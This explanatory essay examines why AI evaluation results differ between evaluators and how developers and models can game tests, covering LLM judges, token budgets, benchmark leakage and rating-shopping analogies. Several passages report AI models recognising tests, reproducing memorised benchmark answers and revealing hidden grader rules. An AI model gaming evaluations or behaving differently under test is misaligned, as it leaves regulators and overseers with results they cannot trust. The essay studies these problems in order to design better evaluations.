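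Singapore's first GSM8K score was a mistake worth correcting, but none of the SQuAD2.0 scores was wrong. They show how well the model reads with a little help and with a lot, and a rule forcing the three institutes to agree would have hidden that difference.

Two later exercises involved more institutes but show less about how much their results differ, because the institutes mostly divided the work instead of duplicating it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. In the second, Singapore ran two open models in ten languages, while most of the other institutes translated prompts and judged answers. The paper found no published exercise after the third, which took place in July 2025.

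The third exercise does show which settings can make evaluators' results differ. The UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per puzzle and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and then changed one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main analysis. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's. That model's average score on one set of puzzles fell by about 39% between the lowest temperature and the highest.

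Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes, although a much larger budget did help in the AI Security Institute's own cyberattack test. A setting that made no difference to the last model's results may therefore still affect the next model's.

### Different scores for the same answers

Evaluators can also disagree about how to grade a model's answers. Many use a second language model as a judge because human reviewers are slow and expensive. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with human reviewers in the second exercise. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language.

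For example, human reviewers rejected 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers as unsafe or irrelevant. The judge rejected 41 of those 81 and accepted everything else, so the model's share of acceptable answers was 80% by the human count and 90% by the judge's. For a second model, the humans rejected 30 answers and the judge 11. The second model was safer by both counts, but its lead was about 13 points according to the humans and 7.5 according to the judge.

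Agents are harder to mark. In the third exercise, the two judges disagreed with humans on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. Some judges passed agents that had begun a harmful task but stopped to ask the user a question, because the task was unfinished. Humans failed those agents for starting it.

Human reviewers don't always agree either. An English-speaking reviewer thought one model's advice on disabling copyright protection was too vague to be useful, but a French-speaking reviewer thought similar advice in French was detailed enough to act on. A Korean reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. Differences between reviewers add to σ_L, and a reviewer's change of mind adds to σ_r. Clearer rules on borderline answers would probably reduce both.

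The scoring rule alone can change results substantially. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model also had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, those five averaged 86%. Someone who checks every answer may care more about the single-try score, while a company that leaves the model unattended should care more about the stricter one. If one evaluator used the lenient rule and another the strict one, a reader could easily mistake the difference for a drop in ability.

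### When outsiders don't get the developer's score

Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to settings but couldn't tell which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a later comparison by Epoch in which one model's score on the same test ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

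The developer may also have tested a more powerful version of its model than the public can use. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch later scored the released model at about 10%. OpenAI had said that it used aggressive computing settings, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* calls its figure a likely upper bound.

Evaluators of Claude Fable 5 had to decide how to score prompts that Anthropic's safeguards flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these prompts instead. Through the developer interface, which most evaluators used, the same prompts produced refusals. An evaluator could count a refusal as a failure or send the prompt to the older model. Counting it as a failure measures Fable 5 with its safeguards, while using the older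 model's answer comes closer to measuring what customers of the apps get. Neither method measures what Fable 5 could do if someone bypassed the safeguards, which a regulator worried about misuse would want to know.

A similar dispute followed a test of seven chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked them how, when and where to vote, and NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. If so, the choice of interface explains little of the error rate, but Anthropic was right to raise the objection because voters mostly use the web version.

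Even the computer that runs the test can change the result. Anthropic found that when a coding test strictly enforced its memory limit, a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The test's public leaderboard uses a more lenient set-up. Two evaluators could run the same model with the same prompts and budget and still get different scores because one used a server that enforced the memory limit more strictly.

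### Experts in other fields disagree too

Experience in other fields suggests that better training for evaluators would only partly reduce the differences between their results. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players.

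The teams had mostly made different, defensible choices about which other factors to account for, such as a player's position. Neither their expertise nor other researchers' ratings of their work explained much of the variation in their results. Even if an accreditor had approved all 29 teams, a reader would still have had to choose between their answers.

Open-ended searches for faults produce even more varied results. In *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (Molich, Ede and colleagues, 2004), nine professional teams looked for usability problems in the Hotmail email website. They reported 310 different problems, of which 232 appeared on only one team's list. *The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed studies in which several people evaluated the same system by the same method. Across these studies, the average overlap between any two evaluators' lists of problems ranged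 from 5% to 65%.

Nine different lists of faults are more useful than nine copies of one list to someone who wants to fix Hotmail, or to a developer that wants to find dangerous behaviour before release. But using the length of a list as a score can mislead, because a system with 40 reported faults may have had a more thorough evaluator than a system with 20.

Checklists reduce this variation but don't remove it. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, if their team had less experience or training, if the team was all male, or if the factory paid for the audit. Auditors were not assigned to factories at random, so some of these differences may come from the factories. Still, a buyer comparing two suppliers' reports would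 have had good reason to check who conducted each audit.

### Making results comparable without fixing the whole test

Evaluators could keep most of their freedom and still share enough for readers to compare their results.

**A common core of tasks.** Every evaluator could run the same small set of tasks, with the same scoring and budget, and spend the rest of its time on its own tests. Readers could then compare systems directly, and could compare results across years if some tasks stayed the same. The core would also help them interpret the other tests. Suppose two models each score 30% on their own evaluator's private test, but one scores 60% on the core and the other 50%. The model that scored 60% probably took the harder private test.

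Epoch AI uses overlaps of this kind on a large scale, combining the 59 benchmarks listed in its *Included benchmarks* into one index covering 264 models. This works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models in the same order. For benchmarks in different subject categories, the median was 0.68. A core could therefore reveal a good deal about a model's general ability, but it could easily miss a model that was unusually good at one dangerous task.

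A single organisation could run the core for everyone, which would remove differences between evaluators there. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* similarly suggests that outside organisations run every benchmark whose scores developers report when they release a model.

AI has no certified reference material, but evaluators could all keep a copy of the same open model as a reference and test it alongside each new model. Suppose one evaluator scores the reference model at 30% and the new model at 45%, while another scores them at 22% and 38%. The new model's scores differ by 7 points, but its lead over the reference model is 15 points for the first evaluator and 16 for the second.

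Subtraction removes the effect of an evaluator's habits only to the extent that they affect both models equally, and it adds some random error because it uses two results. If σ_r is 2 points, as in the illustration above, and σ_L cancels completely, two evaluators' measured leads should agree within about 8 points, much better than 18, without either evaluator changing its method. A harness that suits the new model better than the old one would prevent complete cancellation, so evaluators should probably use several reference models and replace them as they age.

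An evaluator that reports its token budget lets readers see whether a higher score could simply reflect a bigger budget. Reporting scores at several budgets is better still, and needn't require extra runs. Seah and colleagues took attempts made with up to 5 million tokens and estimated the scores under smaller limits by counting only the successes that had used fewer tokens than each limit. An evaluator with a large budget could use the same method to compare its results with those of an evaluator with a small one. The estimates may be slightly off if an agent works differently when told that its budget is tight.

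This matters especially for comparisons over time. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. If evaluators raise that limit each year without saying so, readers will mistake some of the effect of the extra computing for progress in the models.

**Report templates.** A template can require evaluators to state their aim, the exact version of the system, the settings, the scoring method and the uncertainty, much as STREAM does for chemical and biological tests. Readers could then tell whether two evaluators had measured the same thing, but a template can't ensure that they do. The government institutes agree that templates help, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the institutes couldn't agree on how flexible a template should be. A fixed list of settings suits a benchmark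 better than a three-week investigation.

**Repeat evaluations.** A second evaluator could independently redo a sample of jobs. This is the only one of the five remedies that measures how much evaluators differ in their ordinary work, whereas a proficiency test shows how they perform when they know that somebody is checking. If four repeated jobs produced gaps of 3, 5, 8 and 12 points, σ_R would be the square root of half the average squared gap:

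σ_R = √((3² + 5² + 8² + 12²)/(2 × 4)) = 5.5 points

Two evaluators' results should then fall within about 15 points of each other. Four jobs would give only a rough figure, but most AI evaluations now have no such figure at all.

Having a second team repeat an open-ended search can also help estimate how many faults both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a model, another finds 15, and 5 of the faults were found by both. The second team found a quarter of the first team's faults. If it also found about a quarter of all the faults, the total is about 60, and the two teams together have found 30. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

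### Agreeing on the wrong number

People who want evaluators to choose their own methods have a good argument against uniformity, because an identical protocol can measure the wrong thing very precisely. The formula for σ_R has no term for an error that all evaluators share. If ten evaluators had all tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, their results would have agreed closely, but all ten would have missed the near-perfect score it reached with a different adapter.

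The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts this point about prompts in its guidance, but some of its other advice could produce false agreement. It advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch bugs like Singapore's. But an evaluator that investigates only the results that differ from the developer's, and stops when they match, will tend to repeat the developer's mistakes.

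The reply is strongest when the question is what a skilled attacker could do with a model. It is weaker when a hospital wants to know how well two chatbots will work for its staff, because a standard set-up may be close to how the staff will use them. An evaluator could serve both purposes by reporting scores from a standard run and a best-effort run. Readers would compare models on the standard run, and a law about dangerous abilities would apply its threshold to the higher score, after someone had checked the successes for shortcuts.

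The standard run would need checking too. In the third joint exercise, the instructions for one hacking puzzle named a file that didn't exist, and 4 of one model's 10 attempts failed because of this. Every evaluator who used that puzzle would have had the same faulty instructions. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had written fraud tasks for the exercise, but Adan and colleagues point out that the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments. They can't show that this division of work caused the judges' errors. But if evaluators everywhere adopted the same judge, they could all report the same wrong score for Kiswahili, and their agreement would make the score look reliable.

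## How well each approach resists gaming

A shared protocol makes evaluators' results easier to compare, but it also lets developers prepare for a specific test. A developer can train a model on the test, try many versions and report the best score, or build a system that behaves better during the test than afterwards. If approved evaluators choose their own methods, preparing is harder, but the developer has more to gain from picking an evaluator whose methods favor its system.

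### The car that recognised its test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests new cars in a laboratory, using standard driving patterns. Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected this test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned on full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

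Volkswagen's software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs precisely matched the federal test procedure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

Accrediting the laboratory wouldn't have stopped Volkswagen from gaming the emissions test, because a skilled and honest tester could have followed the procedure perfectly and still passed the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University caught the company by testing its cars on the road. Krisher and Daly (2015), of the Associated Press, reported that critics had called the EPA's tests predictable and outdated.

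AI models can increasingly recognise some tests. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the evaluator Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to have access to models' internals.

### Training on the questions

A model doesn't need to recognise a test if it has already learned the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, and could keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the benchmark's next questions and answers in order, reproducing a typing error from the original.

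It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that the government institutes used in their joint exercise. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

When the researchers marked every leaked answer wrong, ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of those problems anyway, but it also misses questions the model had learned in different words. The result does not show that Baidu cheated on purpose, because these benchmarks have been on the public web for years.

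In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured directly how much exposure raises a score. Singh generated 2,048 groups of new coding tasks, each with four possible answers and a private fact that determined which was right. Singh then gave two copies of the same model the facts for different halves of the tasks, to compare a copy that had seen a fact with one that hadn't.

Exposure to the tasks raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points across two models and two kinds of coding task. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 3 to 6 points when he changed the database layout or programming interface. These tasks were artificial, so the effect may differ in size on ordinary benchmarks. But a government that refreshes its test by rewording old questions shouldn't expect that to remove the advantage.

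Keeping part of a test hidden doesn't always prevent gaming. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, grades their work with hidden checks. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without stating how high or low each voice may go. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges from the hidden checks.

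While working normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these mentions, and a capable model might guess some rules correctly. However, an earlier audit of Kimi K3.1 found that it kept following a hidden rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict that rule, which looks much more like memory than guesswork.

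### Submitting many versions

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking members of the public to write a question and choose between two anonymous answers. A developer can't memorise questions that users haven't asked yet, but it can enter many versions of its model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let selected developers test versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so a developer could have moved up several places by publishing the luckier score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

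Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticised, but anyone with access to the Arena could repeat the experiment. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. They also warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use.

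### Shopping for a favourable opinion

If developers can choose among approved evaluators, they can shop for a favourable one, as some companies do with financial auditors. Earlier American research had concluded that such shopping was futile, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) argued that the new opinions should instead be compared with those the companies would have received if they had kept their old auditors.

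Lennox used data on companies that kept their auditors and companies that changed them to predict the opinion each company would get either way. Between 1996 and 1998, American companies were more likely to dismiss an auditor when a new one would probably give a more favorable opinion. Lennox estimated that this opinion shopping motivated 17% of dismissals, though the figure is rough because the motives were inferred statistically. These companies already had to disclose changes of auditor and any recent disagreements, and their auditors worked under common standards, but neither requirement seems to have stopped the shopping.

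Credit ratings provide more evidence. A company that issues a bond usually pays a rating agency to judge the risk that it won't repay. *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) examined 30,499 securities built from mortgages and other loans. Those rated by one agency were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 than those rated by three, after allowing for the type of security and the year of issue.

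The allowances matter a lot. In the raw figures, agencies downgraded only 13% of the securities with one rating but 22% of those with three, perhaps because riskier or more complicated securities needed more ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz acknowledge that this kind of shopping can't explain most of the ratings collapse, since only about 6% of the securities had a single rating.

*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found a similar pattern in ordinary corporate bonds. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to favour the issuer, especially when the bond had only one rating. The effect was strongest for complex bonds that were difficult to rate. This is worrying for AI because evaluators have much less experience judging frontier models than agencies have rating bonds.

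### How disagreement rewards shopping

Shopping can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose approved evaluators score a model's safeguards out of 100, and their results for the same model vary around an average of 70 with a standard deviation of σ. A developer secretly commissions n evaluations and publishes only the highest score. If the results are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is:

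gain = σ × eₙ

Here eₙ is the average highest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. The table also gives the developer's chance of getting at least one score of 75 or more, which matters if a law sets the pass mark at 75.

| Evaluations commissioned | Expected gain if σ = 6 | Chance of passing if σ = 6 | Expected gain if σ = 2 | Chance of passing if σ = 2 |
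|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 3.4 points | 36% | 1.1 points | 1% |
| 3 | 5.1 points | 49% | 1.7 points | 2% |
| 5 | 7.0 points | 68% | 2.3 points | 3% |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 90% | 3.1 points | 6% |

A developer that picks the most favorable of several evaluators gains in proportion to how much the evaluators disagree, which is a strong argument for at least some standardization. Submitting many versions to a fixed test and reporting the best score works the same way, but with less variation to exploit. A developer that entered 27 identical copies in a test with a standard deviation of 2 points would gain about 4 points, less than it would gain by choosing among three evaluators with a standard deviation of 6.

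Requiring every evaluation to be registered before it starts, and every result to be published, would remove the benefit of hiding bad scores. Readers could average all three results, and the average would be as likely to be too low as too high. Even if the two lower scores stayed secret, a reader who knew there had been three evaluations could subtract about 5 points from the published score.

Registration is weaker against a developer that already knows which evaluator is lenient, because that developer needs only one evaluation and the register would show nothing unusual. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, removes this advantage too, because the expected score from a randomly chosen evaluator is the average across evaluators. This works only if the developer cannot reject the evaluator or hide the result and ask for another. MINT Research reports a proposal for a similar rule, under which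 "auditees can pay but not select".

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer has a reason to want an accurate assessment, because it pays the claims if a model causes harm. This should work best for common, moderate losses. An insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has less reason to worry about catastrophes that would cost more.

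### Influencing the evaluator

A developer that stays with one evaluator can learn its habits. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default less often. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to game the information they supplied or to put pressure on the agency. The study can't fully separate companies learning to game the agency from the agency becoming more lenient.

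Sometimes the evaluator reveals its own method. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech 2010) describes software from the rating agency S&P that showed issuers how to get a given rating at the lowest cost and how much of the collateral behind a security they could remove. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied securities backed by corporate loans. The loans had an average rating of around B, well below investment grade, but more than 70% of the securities by value initially had the top rating, AAA. The evidence that issuers built securities to fit the software is partly anecdotal, but if they did, S&P's method had become a fixed test.

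A strict evaluator may also miss problems because developers control its access. A developer could ask for an assessment of its chatbot but exclude the version that can browse the web and run programs. Auditors following the checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) would state whether any part of the system was off limits, but only a required minimum scope would prevent a narrow assessment.

Companies can also try to influence the body that approves evaluators, or cheat on its examinations, as auditors at KPMG and EY cheated on theirs. Brundage and colleagues want the overseer of AI auditors to have many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. A committee that writes a fixed test needs the same protection, because a developer could get difficult questions removed instead of cheating on them.

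### When open methods are harder to game

A good argument for open methods is that a developer can't train a model on a test nobody has written. But this protection lasts only if evaluators keep writing new tests, and the market may not encourage them to. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68% themselves, and the same small group of outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards.

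An evaluator that reuses its private questions may gradually reveal them. Suppose it has 5,000 questions and draws 200 at random for each test. After ten tests on one developer's servers, the developer could have recorded about a third of the questions (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%). If its next model learned the answers to all of them, its score would rise from, say, 60% to about 73%. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, but the evaluator would struggle to check whether the developer had complied.

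Developers would find it harder to prepare for many evaluators with different methods. But those evaluators would also disagree more, so developers would gain more by shopping for a favorable one. The case for letting evaluators choose their own methods is therefore strongest when they renew their tests and someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. If developers can choose among three evaluators that each reuse the same private tests every year, a well-maintained fixed test could be harder to game.

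### Secret banks, fresh tasks and surprises

A government could fix the subject, scoring and budget of a test but keep the questions secret. ISED recommends that evaluators keep part of a test set private and compare scores on the two parts. A much higher score on the public questions would suggest that the model had trained on them. ISED warns that the private part has to be large, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

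The secure-computation trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite aimed to protect such questions while a model answers them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the industry benchmarking group MLCommons and Singapore's AI institute supplied private prompts for the trial. If the technique works for long tests of agents, secret questions could stay secret much longer.

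Evaluators could instead write fresh tasks to a public specification. The specification would give the test's subject (repairing software, for example), difficulty and scoring method, but nobody would see the tasks beforehand. China's rules for generative AI leave developers to assemble the question banks, which is convenient but lets them choose the questions they are tested on.

MaxxBench, a coding benchmark, renews tasks with less work by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 existing ones. On the changed tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 76% to 63%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changed tasks were harder, rather than because the models could no longer rely on memorised answers. Evaluators using fresh tasks would need to try them on reference models first, or they could mistake a harder test for a weaker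 model.

After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, EPA added tests that manufacturers couldn't predict. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers that EPA might test their cars under any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles. Chris Grundler, a senior EPA official, refused to describe the new tests and told reporters, "They don't need to know," according to Good Morning America. EPA could still use the standard cycles to compare cars.

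An AI evaluator could add its own unannounced tasks to the common set. It could also buy access as an ordinary customer and check whether the product behaves like the version the developer submitted. A law would have to define fair conditions and specify what happens if a model does well on the common tasks but badly on the unannounced ones.

### What secrecy costs

If a test is secret, outsiders can't look for mistakes like those in FrontierMath's answer key, or judge whether the questions are relevant or biased. A developer that fails may be unable to challenge a wrong answer key without seeing the question. UK AISI reports that the government institutes want evaluations to be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but haven't settled how much information evaluators should share.

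People who rely on a secret test have to trust whoever wrote and marked it, so secrecy increases the need for competent and independent evaluators. Secrecy also makes the questions worth stealing. In auditing, for example, inspection lists were leaked to KPMG.

The EPA's approach reduces the drawbacks of secrecy, because the pollution limits are public and only some of the driving conditions are secret. An AI regulator could similarly publish the specification, scoring rules and pass mark, and let a second approved evaluator inspect the secret questions. The evaluator could publish retired questions with the models' answers, unless the content was dangerous. Outsiders would then find some mistakes in time to correct the next test, though too late to change the original decision.
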